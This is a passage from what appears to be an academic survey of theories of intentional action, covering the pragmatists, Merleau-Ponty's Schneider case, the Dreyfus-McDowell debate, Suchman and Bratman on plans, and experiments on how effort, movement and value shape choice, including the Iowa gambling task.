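The pragmatists have no equally clear benchmark. They say goals arise from the situation, but it is not obvious where a situation begins and ends, or which of its features matter. Whitford partly conceded the point. Colapietro calls the notion "admittedly elusive" and says one can stretch it to include ever wider surroundings. A couple's quarrel is a situation, but so are their marriage and the housing market that keeps them living together. If a researcher may choose among these after seeing what the couple did, the theory will fit any outcome. Beckert accepts that a situation leaves more than one response open, and describes the process as undetermined but not unstructured. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to say in advance which responses the structure rules out.

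The blog post *A pragmatist action theory* (2011) praises Joas's account as a richer description of action but finds nothing in it that contradicts rational-choice or norm-based theories, since creative people also have purposes, if more diffuse ones, and respond to norms. It compares Joas's actors to a basketball player who drives towards the basket while adjusting to nine other people. This example suits the post's conclusion because the rules of the game fix what counts as scoring, and only the route to the basket changes. No such rules fix the goal when someone chooses a career or designs a house for a client who can't yet say what she wants.

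The two sides disagree about something observable only if there are limits on how the portfolio can change. If a theorist may add a new desire whenever someone does something unexpected, the portfolio can fit any behavior and so predicts nothing. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed limits for agents who discover options they had never thought of. Such an agent keeps her preferences among the outcomes she already knew, and the old events stay as likely as before relative to one another. Dewey's view suggests that this will sometimes fail. For the carmaker's engineers, the lighter brake should add an item to their list, but it may also change how much they care about cost compared with durability, two things they had already ranked.

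A reversal of that kind would not be enough to settle the matter, because the engineers might just have learned that durability matters less in a light car, which would be a change in belief. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could pair each designer with an observer of similar background who sees every sketch and hears every conversation but makes no decisions, and ask both to rank their aims for the project before and after it. If only new information changes people's rankings, designers and observers should change theirs about equally, but if goals take shape in acting, the designers should change theirs more. Even if they did, a defender of the portfolio could say that people learn things from handling materials that they can't learn by watching, or that they come to like whatever they have worked hard on. But both claims are about what taking part does to a person, so a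 theorist who relied on them would have to include the activity itself in the model.

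## Habit, skill and the body in intentional action

A woman walking to dinner chooses her destination but does not decide on most of the movements that take her there. She steps round a puddle, shifts her bag to the other shoulder and slows down before a crossing. Unlike a stumble, these movements are intentional, and if someone asked about the puddle, she could say that she was avoiding it. Either she formed dozens of small intentions along the way, or people can act intentionally without first forming an intention that represents the goal.

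### Habit before single actions

In *Pragmatism as a Philosophy of Action*, the Finnish sociologist Erkki Kilpinen contrasts the pragmatists' view with what he calls "mind-first" explanation, in which a person forms an intention or plan and then carries it out. The pragmatists accepted that people sometimes act this way, but thought that most of the time they act from habit, without first forming an intention. They held this view partly because they were writing after Darwin and did not want to separate human action sharply from the behavior of other animals.

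David Hume used "habit" for whatever comes from past repetition without new reasoning. In his sense, people first do something deliberately and, after enough repetition, do it without thinking. Kilpinen argues that the pragmatists reversed this order. They began with continuing patterns of behaviour, and held that a single action stands out mainly when something interrupts the pattern. Single actions can be picked out of the pattern, like stills from a reel of film. Judges and moralists need to do this because they have to ask whether Mr Smith hit Mr Jones. Kilpinen thinks philosophers took the concept of a single action, which suits such questions, and used it to describe action in general.

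Habits of this kind can be intelligent. Dewey said that carpenters and scientists alike know with their habits, and that an adult knows more than a baby about the same object because the adult has formed habits the baby hasn't. Mead described a labourer who has skill but no theory, and who is helpless outside his usual workshop. He wanted workers who could tell the designer of a tool where it fails in use. In *The Rationality of Action*, Bowman (2005) quotes Peirce's view that no habit is more useful than that of easily taking up and dropping habits of mind.

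James fits this picture less well. He called habit the "enormous fly-wheel of society" and thought it keeps people in the lives they were brought up to. He also advised making the details of daily life automatic to free the mind for better things, a view of habit close to the ordinary idea of routine.

In *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, Kilpinen argues against the philosopher Stephen Turner, who held that we can speak of our habits of mind only indirectly, through complex inferences. Kilpinen replies that people can be aware of their own habits and talk about them. For example, a driver may notice that she brakes late and try to change this. But once habit includes reflection by definition, the claim that habit explains intelligent action rules out very little. A defender of prior intentions will say that the driver's resolution to brake earlier is one. The pragmatists'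 better point is that she was already driving, competently and on purpose, before she had anything to resolve.

### Schneider and motor intentionality

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty looked for evidence in people whose injuries had disturbed the normal connection between knowing and moving. His main case in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) was Johann Schneider, a 24-year-old miner who was wounded in the back of the head by mine splinters in June 1915. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb studied him in Frankfurt from 1916.

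*Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider* (Jensen, 2009) reports that Schneider could take out a handkerchief and blow his nose much as anyone does, and could take out a match and light a lamp when asked. But when researchers blindfolded him and told him to point to his nose, he could not do so in the normal, immediate way. To draw a circle in the air, he first moved his whole body, then only his arm, waving it about until he felt that part of the movement belonged to a circle. He then finished the circle promptly.

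Jensen shows that Schneider, when blindfolded, could neither grasp his nose nor point to it normally, though many retellings say he could grasp it on command but not point to it. Merleau-Ponty's famous question, how someone can know where his nose is for the purpose of holding it but not for the purpose of pointing to it, was about a different patient.

Merleau-Ponty used these cases against a view he called intellectualism, which divides a bodily action into a conscious intention that represents the goal and a physical movement that the intention causes. Jensen finds two arguments in his discussion. First, Schneider can find his nose with a handkerchief although he seems to lack the knowledge of its position that he would need to point to it, so an intentional movement does not require such knowledge. Second, Schneider can't simply draw a circle when ordered to, although he understands the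 order, recognises a circle when he makes one, and has a working arm. A representation of the goal and a healthy limb are therefore not sufficient for the movement. Merleau-Ponty concluded that people have a "motor intentionality", a way of being directed at things through bodily readiness to deal with them.

The two arguments are hard to reconcile because, as the philosopher Richard Zaner noticed in 1964, motor intentionality appears to be both what Schneider kept and what he lost. Jensen recommends relying on the argument from the circle, because Schneider's remaining abilities may reflect compensation for his brain injury rather than normal skill alone. Merleau-Ponty also made Schneider's abilities and normal skill look more alike than the evidence allowed. Goldstein had described healthy people's movements as flowing from the situation by themselves, but Merleau-Ponty quoted this description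 as Schneider's own words.

There are doubts about the patient too. *Patient Schn* (Marotta and Behrmann, 2004) reviews the later examinations. Richard Jung found that Schneider recognised most objects and seemed to start his tracing movements only when psychologists tested him. Eberhard Bay found that his head movements while reading did not match the letters. Georg Goldenberg has suggested that Goldstein and Gelb embellished the case and that Schneider learned to be the patient they wanted. Marotta and Behrmann partly defend the case by noting that other patients with similar damage have taken up tracing unprompted. Jensen adds that Schneider may have recovered by the 1940s, after years of running a grocery shop. Most of these doubts concern his eyesight, but he found a circle by feel in much the same way as he traced, so his case alone is not enough to support a theory of action.

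A better-documented patient, D.F., lost much of her ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, draws on experiments in which the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed D.F. a slot in a disc, set at one of four angles. She could not say how the slot was tilted, or turn a second slot to match it. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she did it accurately, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved.

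D.F.'s case shows that people can guide a movement by features of an object that they can't report, which counts against the view that a conscious judgement must come first. It is weaker evidence against representations as such. Milner and Goodale explained her case by two streams of visual information in the brain, one for judgement and one for action, and the stream for action may well represent the angle of the slot. Kelly argues that grasping differs more deeply from pointing. A householder can point to where a stolen table used to stand, but nobody can grasp a mug that isn't there, and people who mime grasping a remembered object shape their grip differently from people who reach for a real one. José Luis Bermúdez reads Schneider more cautiously. He suggests that grasping and pointing use two ways of representing the same place, much as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for Venus.

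### The body as more than an instrument

Parsons counted the body as part of the actor's situation. Joas complains in *La créativité de l'agir* that most theories of action do not mention the body, out of a kind of theoretical prudishness, and so take it for granted as a tool that carries out whatever the actor intends.

Joas's favourite counterexample is Merleau-Ponty's description of falling asleep. A person who tries hard to sleep stays awake, but she can lie down, close her eyes, breathe slowly like a sleeper, and wait for sleep to come. Joas calls this "passive intentionality", because she deliberately stops controlling her body. He adds the examples of laughing and crying, following the philosopher Helmuth Plessner. Plessner thought people laugh when a situation has too many conflicting meanings for any single coherent response, and cry when its meaning overwhelms them. Neither reaction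 works properly if someone produces it on purpose.

A defender of the standard models can reply that the woman in bed has a clear goal, and that lying still with her eyes closed is her means to it. Laughter may not be an intentional action. These examples show that the body does not always do what we intend, which Weik (2012) calls its "material stubbornness" in *Introducing “The Creativity of Action” Into Institutionalist Theory*, but they do not show that people act intentionally without goals.

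Joas makes the more ambitious argument that people have access to their bodies only through the body schema, which they acquire from being among other people. Halák, in *Body schema dynamics in Merleau-Ponty*, describes the schema as a background against which people perceive the world, and distinguishes it from the body image, which is more like a representation of one's own body. On Joas's account, the capacity to act at all depends on this schema. Unlike a carpenter, who exists before she picks up a hammer, a child does not first have a will and then find a body to use.

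If so, "instrument" is the wrong word for the body, at least when describing how agency begins. An adult can still treat her hand as a tool, as a pianist does when drilling a difficult passage, and Joas allows for this. He wants a theory that covers both gaining control of the body and learning to relax it. Colapietro doubts that the schema can explain so much, since there is more to having a body than the way it is present to its owner.

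### Experts without goals

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned Merleau-Ponty's ideas into a theory of expertise. Beginners follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, and a chess novice counts the value of the pieces. With practice, people stop relying on rules. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) holds that the body stores skills as dispositions to respond to the "solicitations" of a situation, the ways it draws a skilled person to act. In an art gallery, for example, a large painting leads visitors to step back until they can see it well.

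Dreyfus denied that such a response needs a representation of its goal. A tennis player mid-rally feels a tension when her stroke is going slightly wrong and adjusts until it eases, without picturing the position she will end up in. He compared this feeling to a radio beacon that warns a pilot only when the plane strays off course. He also borrowed Merleau-Ponty's analogy of a soap bubble, which becomes round because each bit of film responds to the forces next to it, though nothing in the bubble represents a sphere.

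The bubble is the less helpful comparison because it cannot make a mistake, whereas a tennis player who hits the ball into the net has failed at something. The beacon allows for error, but only because somebody chose the course.

### Searle's and McDowell's replies

The American philosopher John Searle agreed that people often act intentionally without planning to. In *Intentionality* (1983) he distinguished a prior intention, formed before acting, from an intention in action, which is part of the act itself. A man who suddenly hits another may have had no prior intention, but he was still trying to hit him. To show that this trying is separate from the movement, Searle cited William James's description of a patient who had no feeling in his arm. The patient, with his eyes closed, was told to raise the arm while someone secretly held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find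 that it had not moved.

On Searle's view, an intention in action has content because something would count as its success, but that content need not specify every muscle movement. His example is a skier who starts by following instructions such as "lean downhill". After enough practice, the skier no longer follows the instructions, even unconsciously, because they have been made unnecessary by a capacity in what Searle called the Background, a set of abilities that are not themselves representations. He argued that there must be such abilities, because a rule has no effect until someone can apply it, and if applying it always required another rule, nobody could ever start.

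Kilpinen treats the skier as a case of cognition becoming bodily, and quotes the champion Ingemar Stenmark, who said that his feet think much faster than his brain in a race. Searle and Dreyfus could both accept the remark, but they disagree about what governs such movements. Searle thinks the skier's intention to get round the next gate governs all the small movements that serve it, even those the skier never thinks about. Dreyfus replied that absorbed people often have no such intention. For example, people in a lift move apart to the distance their culture considers proper, without planning to and without knowing what that distance is.

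The lift is a good example for Dreyfus, but its passengers may not be moving intentionally. If someone asked one of them why she had moved, she might well answer, "Did I?" The tennis player would never say that about her backhand, and her readiness to say what she was doing is a reason to side with Searle about her.

John McDowell, a South African philosopher who debated Dreyfus from 2005, put this readiness at the centre of his account. He held that skilled action involves concepts even when the agent isn't reflecting. A woman who catches a frisbee puts into practice her concept of a thing to do, namely catching this, without consulting the concept first. A dog may catch the frisbee as neatly, but it can't give or ask for reasons, and McDowell thought that the woman's ability to do so changes what she is doing when she catches it.

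Dreyfus answered with the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to think about his easy throws to first base and could no longer make them reliably. He took this to show that thought disrupts skill. McDowell replied that the example shows only the harm of detached attention to one's movements, and that a concept can guide an action without the agent reflecting on it.

McDowell explains well why people are answerable for what they do without thinking. He says much less about how the woman and the dog reach the frisbee in time, which they presumably do in similar ways. The woman can say afterwards what she did, but this doesn't settle whether the concept played any part in the half second before the catch.

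### Chess against the clock

Dreyfus often turned to chess, where planning looks essential. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a demonstration with Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played games at about five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own. The brothers concluded that Kaplan could not have been analysing the position, because the sums had taken up his capacity for analysis.

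One man's games against a weaker opponent are limited evidence, particularly without a record of how much better he would have played without adding numbers. Adding numbers may also be the wrong distraction. In 1996 the psychologist Trevor Robbins and colleagues had chess players choose moves while doing other tasks. Repeating a word aloud did little harm to their play, but tapping a pattern on a keypad or producing random letters made it worse. This suggests that players use spatial memory and general attention to analyze positions, and mental arithmetic may have left Kaplan some of both.

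The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a computer program to find serious errors by elite grandmasters in chess games at normal tournament speed, where players have hours, and in rapid games, where each had less than half an hour. The grandmasters made more such errors in the rapid games. More time to think evidently improves their moves, as one would expect if they look ahead and compare lines of play.

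Dreyfus never denied that experts deliberate when they have time, and even rapid chess allows perhaps half a minute a move, so these results do not directly test his claim about games played at five seconds a move. They do count against treating intuition as the whole of chess mastery. Chabris and Hearst's finding that grandmasters made about as many errors in rapid games when they could see the board as when they played blindfold is harder for him to explain. A blindfolded player has no visible board to solicit a move. Whatever draws her towards one must be a position she is keeping in mind, which looks very much like a mental representation, even if she has no prior intention about the move itself.

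### Plans as resources

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of inexperienced users trying to operate a photocopier with a computerised help system at Xerox's research centre in California. The designers had assumed that each user would follow a plan, and had programmed the system to work out which step the user had reached. But it could detect only a few events, such as the press of a button. When users misunderstood an instruction and did something that happened to resemble the next step, the system continued as if they had followed it correctly, and the result puzzled them.

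Suchman concluded in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action and do not control it. In her example, a canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then paddle hard to the right. Once in the water, she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. The plan is useful because it puts her in a good position to use that skill.

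Suchman's argument counts against the belief that people execute detailed programs, but it leaves goals in place. She opened the book by contrasting European navigators, who set a course and keep to it, with navigators from Truk in the Pacific, who steer by responding to wind, waves and stars as they meet them. The Trukese navigator has no plan of the European sort, but he knows which island he is trying to reach. Her argument is therefore easier to accept than Dreyfus's claim that people need no goal in mind.

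In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to Suchman and others who studied "situated action", or action that depends on its immediate circumstances. They argued that researchers could model such action with symbols and had already done so. Their examples included Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi did not plan ahead, and its designers presented it as an alternative to traditional artificial intelligence. But Vera and Simon pointed out that it kept track of things like "the bee I am chasing", and they counted anything that stands for a bee in this way as a symbol.

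Their reply succeeds against the claim that quick reactions to circumstances rule out inner symbols, partly because they defined symbols broadly, as patterns that can denote something. But such a broad definition tells us less about how a mind works. Suchman objected that they had grouped researchers with quite different aims into one school. She had been asking how people use plans, and a symbolic model of the canoeist's reactions could be correct without making the plan made on the bank any more complete.

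### What plans are for

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain how people with limited time and knowledge plan their lives. People also need intentions, which settle a question so that they can stop thinking about it. Suppose two bookshops are equally good and equally near. A man who wants books has no reason to prefer either, but once he intends to go to one, he can arrange to meet a friend there.

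Intentions can do this because people don't reconsider them at every moment, and because they have to fit together. Someone who intends to be in Boston on Tuesday has a reason to look for a train, and should not agree to a meeting in Chicago that afternoon. Plans are also usually partial. She can decide on Boston now and leave choosing a train until Monday, which is close to Suchman's point that plans leave out the details. Unlike Suchman, Bratman holds that plans also rule out some options, and that an agent who ignores hers without good reason is making a mistake.

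Cooperation strengthens Bratman's case. Two people who paint a house together need more than a shared wish for a painted house. If one insists on red and the other on blue, they have no joint plan, so Bratman required that the details of their plans be able to mesh. Dewey's ends-in-view suit cooperation less well because they stay open to revision. The walker's host, for example, had timed dinner for seven o'clock and might have preferred her to keep to her intention rather than arrive late.

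Bratman thought that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that thing. He imagined a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. If he hits the left-hand target, he does so intentionally. But if he had intended to hit it, he would by the same reasoning have intended to hit the other, and it would be irrational to have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. Since the man is not being irrational, Bratman concluded that he had neither intention and was guided by some other one, such as to hit one of the two targets.

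Most of these accounts could explain some part of the same canoe trip. Bratman's theory best explains how four friends arrive at the same river on a Saturday in April with two cars and enough paddles. Suchman's explains what they do on the bank when they study the rapids. The pragmatists' account explains what happens when a fallen tree blocks their usual line and the most experienced of them has to think about a stretch she has run twenty times. Joas would be interested in how cold hands and fright change what she is able to want. McDowell's account explains why it is fair to ask her afterwards why she went left.

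Searle and Dreyfus agree that the paddler had no prior intention to make that single stroke, but they disagree about how to explain it. Searle thinks it was part of carrying out an intention to get through the gap, while Dreyfus thinks she was responding directly to the water. Her memory of the run won't settle the matter, because Searle does not expect her to have noticed that intention as a separate thought.

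## Experiments on how choosing and moving are connected

In a serial picture of action, people perceive their options, work out what each is worth, choose one, and only then prepare to move. Researchers test this picture by recording neurons in the half second before a movement, mostly in monkeys, or by making one of two movements harder and seeing whether people choose differently.

This picture is close to the list of mental processes that psychologists derived from the expected-utility formula. *How action selection can be embodied* calls it the "sandwich model", with thinking as the filling between perception and action, and says that very few scientists would now explicitly endorse it. It still influences how experiments are designed. Researchers who study choices between lotteries, for example, usually treat a volunteer's button press as a neutral report of a decision already made.

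The Montreal neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed an alternative, the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for a creature with a given body and skills. For example, a bird can perch on a low branch, and a climber can use it as a handhold. In *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, Cisek (2007) starts from two problems that animals constantly face, which action to perform and exactly how to perform it. On the serial picture, the brain solves the first before it starts on the second. Cisek thinks it works on both together. On his view, a walker who comes to a puddle starts to prepare both a step to the left and a step to the right. The two preparations compete, gaining or losing strength as she takes in the depth of the water and the traffic, and the outcome of this competition is her choice.

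On the serial account, she never prepares the step she does not take, whereas on Cisek's account she partly prepares it.

### Monkeys with two targets

Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, looked for half-prepared movements in monkeys. They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, where many neurons are active while a monkey prepares to reach, each most strongly for reaches in one preferred direction. Two possible targets appeared, and the monkey had to wait for a nondirectional cue that identified the correct one. During the wait, 43% of the direction-sensitive neurons involved in the task fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Together, the neurons carried two signals at once, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other faded. The activity also predicted the monkey's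 incorrect choices, which suggests that the neurons were preparing a movement and not just registering what was on the screen.

Coallier, Michelet and Kalaska (2015), in *Dorsal premotor cortex*, found something similar when the evidence itself was ambiguous. Monkeys had to reach for the target that matched the more common colour in a checkerboard, and neurons for both targets briefly became active before one group became dominant.

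These findings came from averages over many trials, because the researchers had recorded one neuron at a time. If a monkey plans a left reach on half the trials and a right reach on the rest, the average will show some activity for both directions, even though the monkey never planned two reaches at once. Cisek and Kalaska had a test to rule out this kind of random guessing. But in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) simulated a monkey that guessed the same reach on nearly every trial, and the test wrongly classified it as planning both.

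They then avoided averaging by recording more than a hundred neurons at a time in two macaques. From trials with one target, they learned what the combined activity looked like when a monkey was preparing to reach in each direction. On trials with two opposite targets, they checked from moment to moment whether the activity resembled preparation for one reach or both. They scored it on an index that is 0 for a single plan and rises towards 1 as the activity resembles both plans more closely. In simulations of monkeys that planned both reaches, about 85% of scores were above 0.2. In the two real monkeys, only 6% and 3% were, compared with 3% and 1% when there was one target.

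The monkeys seem to have picked a target soon after the pair appeared, and to have switched if the cue showed they were wrong. On average, they favoured one target of a pair about three times in four, for no obvious reason, and some of their favourites changed between sessions. They were reluctant to switch. One monkey reached for the wrong target on 16% of trials and the other on 27%. In over 90% of these errors, the monkey either kept to its first plan despite the cue or went back to it at the last moment.

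Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too easy to require two plans, since the monkeys had nothing to memorise and plenty of time, and that longer training might produce double plans. If their result holds more widely, it removes some of the best evidence for competition between movements in this part of the brain. But it doesn't restore the serial picture, because the monkeys prepared a reach before they had the information they needed to choose well, and this early plan seems to have affected what they chose. A defender of stages can say that each monkey made a provisional choice, prepared the reach, and later chose again. On that account, though, an earlier movement plan can interfere with a later choice, which the original picture did not allow.

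Experiments on human behaviour have not settled the question either. When people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, their hands often set off between the two. Some researchers interpret this path as an average of two plans, but it could also be a single sensible plan for someone who expects to have to turn. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025) reports that people start more slowly and are better at stopping when they choose between two targets than when they reach for one. It attributes both effects to competition between the plans, which weakens each of them. But a slower start leaves more time to stop, whatever causes the delay.

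### Effort and what people report seeing

If choosing comes before moving, the effort a response takes should not affect a judgement about what is on a screen. Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017), in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, showed people a cloud of dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the others moved at random. Participants pushed one handle with the left hand to answer "left" and another with the right hand to answer "right". The researchers gradually stiffened the left handle until it resisted 1.8 times as strongly as the right one, and analysed data only from participants who said they had not noticed.

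The ten people in the first experiment became less likely to answer "left". Leftward motion had to be 4.3 percentage points stronger for them to give both answers equally often, on a scale where the clearest displays had 51% of the dots drifting together. A second group showed almost the same bias, although they had only pushed the handles in response to arrows while the resistance increased and had not judged any dots during that time.

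Another fourteen people alternated between pushing the handles and saying "left" or "right" aloud. Their judgements shifted by 7.1 points when they used their hands and by 3.0 when they spoke, though "left" takes no more effort to say than "right". In a final experiment, people answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether they could see a drift in a given direction. They became no worse at distinguishing a leftward drift from random motion, but they became more reluctant to report one, so the bias was not just a reluctance to say "left".

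Hagura and colleagues looked for the source of this bias using a standard model of such decisions, in which evidence pushes a running total up or down until it reaches the boundary for one answer. The stiff handle might have changed the evidence, so that the total drifted towards the easier answer even when the dots moved at random. Or the total might have started closer to the easier answer's boundary. The choices and reaction times of 45 people fitted the second explanation: the starting point moved by a median of 5.6%, and the drift did not change reliably. So people probably needed less evidence for the easier answer, rather than seeing the dots differently. The analysis covers only answers given by hand, because the researchers did not time the spoken ones.

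An economist can explain the answers people gave by hand, since someone who can hardly tell which way the dots are moving may as well push the lighter handle. The spoken answers are harder to explain this way, because the handles no longer mattered. They look like a habit carried over from using the handles, though a short-lived one, since the bias weakened within seven spoken answers in the last experiment.

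Some of the economist's opponents also have trouble explaining the spoken answers. In their theories, each possible movement gathers its own evidence, and no central process judges the dots. A bias against moving the left hand should then have affected only responses made with that hand, but it carried over to spoken answers. Hagura and colleagues conclude that either a central process makes such judgements or the separate processes share information about the effort each movement takes.

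Other experiments have found similar biases. *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions* (2015) estimated that a slightly harder reach added about 6.6 percentage points of drift, and *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* (2025) found that effort also biased judgements of still patterns. But in *Sensorimotor faculties bias choice behavior* (2025), people's handedness influenced which of two keys they pressed when they were free to choose, but not when they had to choose by listening to sounds. A very small difference in effort may affect choices only when people have little other basis for choosing.

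### Choosing on foot

In *Body dynamics of gait affect value-based decisions*, Grießbach, Incagli and colleagues (2021) had people make choices while walking. Each participant walked towards an obstacle and passed it on the left or the right to collect the points offered on that side, such as 60 on one side and 40 on the other. How hard it is for someone to turn left or right depends on which foot they are standing on. Someone standing on their right foot can easily step out to the left with their left leg, but to go right they have to cross it in front of the other leg, which is less stable.

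When people saw the points before they set off, they took the larger number 99.9% of the time and arranged their steps so that they seldom had to cross their legs. In another experiment, the points appeared only about half a second before the deciding step, and people chose the larger number less often if it required a crossed step. When both sides offered 50 points, the odds in favour of the easier turn were nearly four to one.

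A third experiment varied how early the points appeared. People's choices depended on which foot they would have on the ground at the obstacle, not on which foot was down when they saw the points. With more warning, they also changed how many steps they took or where they placed their feet, so that the side with more points became easier to reach. They evidently anticipated awkward steps and often adjusted their walking to avoid them. We would hardly expect this if the body simply pulled them towards the easiest movement of the moment.

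Grießbach, Raßbach and colleagues (2022), in *Embodied decisions during walking*, found that walkers took the higher reward over 96% of the time, and that the position of their feet changed these choices by only about two percentage points. The effect rose to 14 points when the researchers left less room for the feet. They had expected heavier legs to strengthen it, but weights of 2.5 kg on each ankle made no reliable difference. Swinging the left leg may therefore just bring "left" to mind, though that would not explain why people also preferred a turn of 15 degrees to one of 90, which fits the idea that they were saving effort.

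Grießbach, Raßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-tasking modulates movement speed but not value-based choices during walking*, then tried to separate the weighing of rewards from the weighing of effort. They suspected that only weighing rewards uses working memory, so they asked 37 people to memorise a series of high and low tones as they walked. If they were right, memorising the tones should have weakened the influence of rewards on people's choices but not the influence of effort. Neither influence changed reliably, though people walked more slowly and missed more time limits. This is weak evidence that weighing rewards and weighing effort are inseparable, because the statistics barely favour no change over a modest change in the influence of effort, and slightly favour a modest change in the influence of rewards.

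### Neurons that respond to value

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) found evidence that the brain can value things apart from the movements needed to get them, even though effort affects many choices. In their experiment, monkeys chose between two juices by moving their eyes. If a monkey was equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, they inferred that a drop of grape was worth three of apple to that monkey. They then compared these values with the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others reflected the value of the juice the monkey chose, or which juice it was. The neurons responded the same way when the juices swapped sides and the monkey had to look the other way for the same drink.

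There is some evidence that these neurons contribute to the choice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* points out that chance fluctuations in their activity correlate with variations in what monkeys choose, and that electrical stimulation of the region can bias or disrupt decisions. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other and found that many neurons reflected the difference in value between them once the second appeared.

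However, *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that an extra drop of juice raises the firing rate less when the offers range widely than when they are all small. Monkeys' preferences between juices still stay the same, so something else in the circuit must correct for the change.

Studies of other animals gave mixed results. The mouse study found matching groups of neurons, but their activity depended on where each juice was offered. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose as before when researchers silenced the middle part of the region, and notes that many orbitofrontal neurons do not respond to value alone.

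The juice experiment of 2006 also left effort out, because looking left is no harder for a monkey than looking right. Xinying Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) therefore made some juices require a larger eye movement than others, and told the monkeys which juices were on offer and how large a movement each required before showing them where to look. Neurons reflected the monkey's choice of juice before the monkey could have known which way to move its eyes. At least in this task, a monkey could take effort into account and still choose a juice before it prepared a particular movement.

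### Combining goods and movements

Many models now give a role to both kinds of neuron. *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops in the expression and acquisition* describes a version in which one pathway from the visual areas specifies possible movements, while another identifies objects and, with the help of areas involved in emotion and reward, estimates their value. These estimates strengthen some of the competing movements and weaken others. This fits *Dorsal premotor cortex is involved in switching motor plans* (Pastor-Bernier, Tremblay and Cisek, 2012), which reports that activity for each possible movement depends on how desirable that movement is compared with the alternatives.

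Nathan Lepora and Giovanni Pezzulo proposed that movement also influences choice, which they call embodied choice. For example, someone might be crossing a square with a café on either side and no strong preference between them. If she drifts a little to the left while deciding, the left café becomes the nearer one, which gives her a reason to choose it.

These models help explain why different laboratories get different results. A monkey that learns about the juices long before it can move has time to choose between drinks, while a walker who sees the points in mid-stride has to choose between steps. But a model that allows both kinds of choice can fit almost any result after the fact, unless it predicts beforehand how much each will count. The time available is the most promising basis for such a prediction, since Grießbach's walkers could avoid awkward steps more easily when they saw the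 points early.

### Gut feelings and the Iowa gambling task

In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed another role for the body in choice. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, as the survey *Unconscious knowledge* explains, people come to associate situations with the bodily changes that accompany emotions. In a similar situation, the association steers them towards or away from an option, and they may experience this as a gut feeling. The body need not react each time, because the brain can often simulate the reaction. Damasio thought the association depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline.

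Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players turn over cards from four decks. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* give the payoffs, which come to the following over ten cards:

| Deck | Win on each card | Cards with a loss | Total losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
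| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually switched to decks C and D, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept choosing A and B. In 1997 Bechara's team reported that healthy players also began to sweat slightly before taking a card from a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. If so, a bodily signal played the role that a belief has in the standard model.

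Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the players knew more than they had reported. Bechara's team had asked broad questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland had people rate each deck and estimate what it would pay, at regular intervals. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. This undermines the claim that players chose well without knowing why, but Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so they could not show that bodily signals had no effect on the choices.

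Bechara and his colleagues replied in 2005 that knowledge is not enough, because some of their patients could say which decks were bad and still chose from them. A defender of the belief-desire model can accept this and say that these patients have the right beliefs but no longer care enough about later losses. That answer keeps the essentials of the model, but it leaves open whether caring about a loss depends on being able to feel something when thinking about it.

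Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' sweating and, after every ten cards, asked them about the decks. Players typically began to show partial knowledge around the twentieth card, but they never sweated more before one kind of deck than the other. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) found no support for the hypothesis in a different game, where the chances kept changing, though it warns against treating a failed prediction as a refutation.

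Another weakness of the game is that a player who likes frequent wins will be drawn to one good deck and one bad one, because decks B and D each lead to a loss on only one card in ten. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, argue that the players in that study were guided more by how often they won and lost than by the long-run result. If so, the game is a poor test of foresight, whether foresight comes from knowledge or from feeling.

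### Stages, values and preferences

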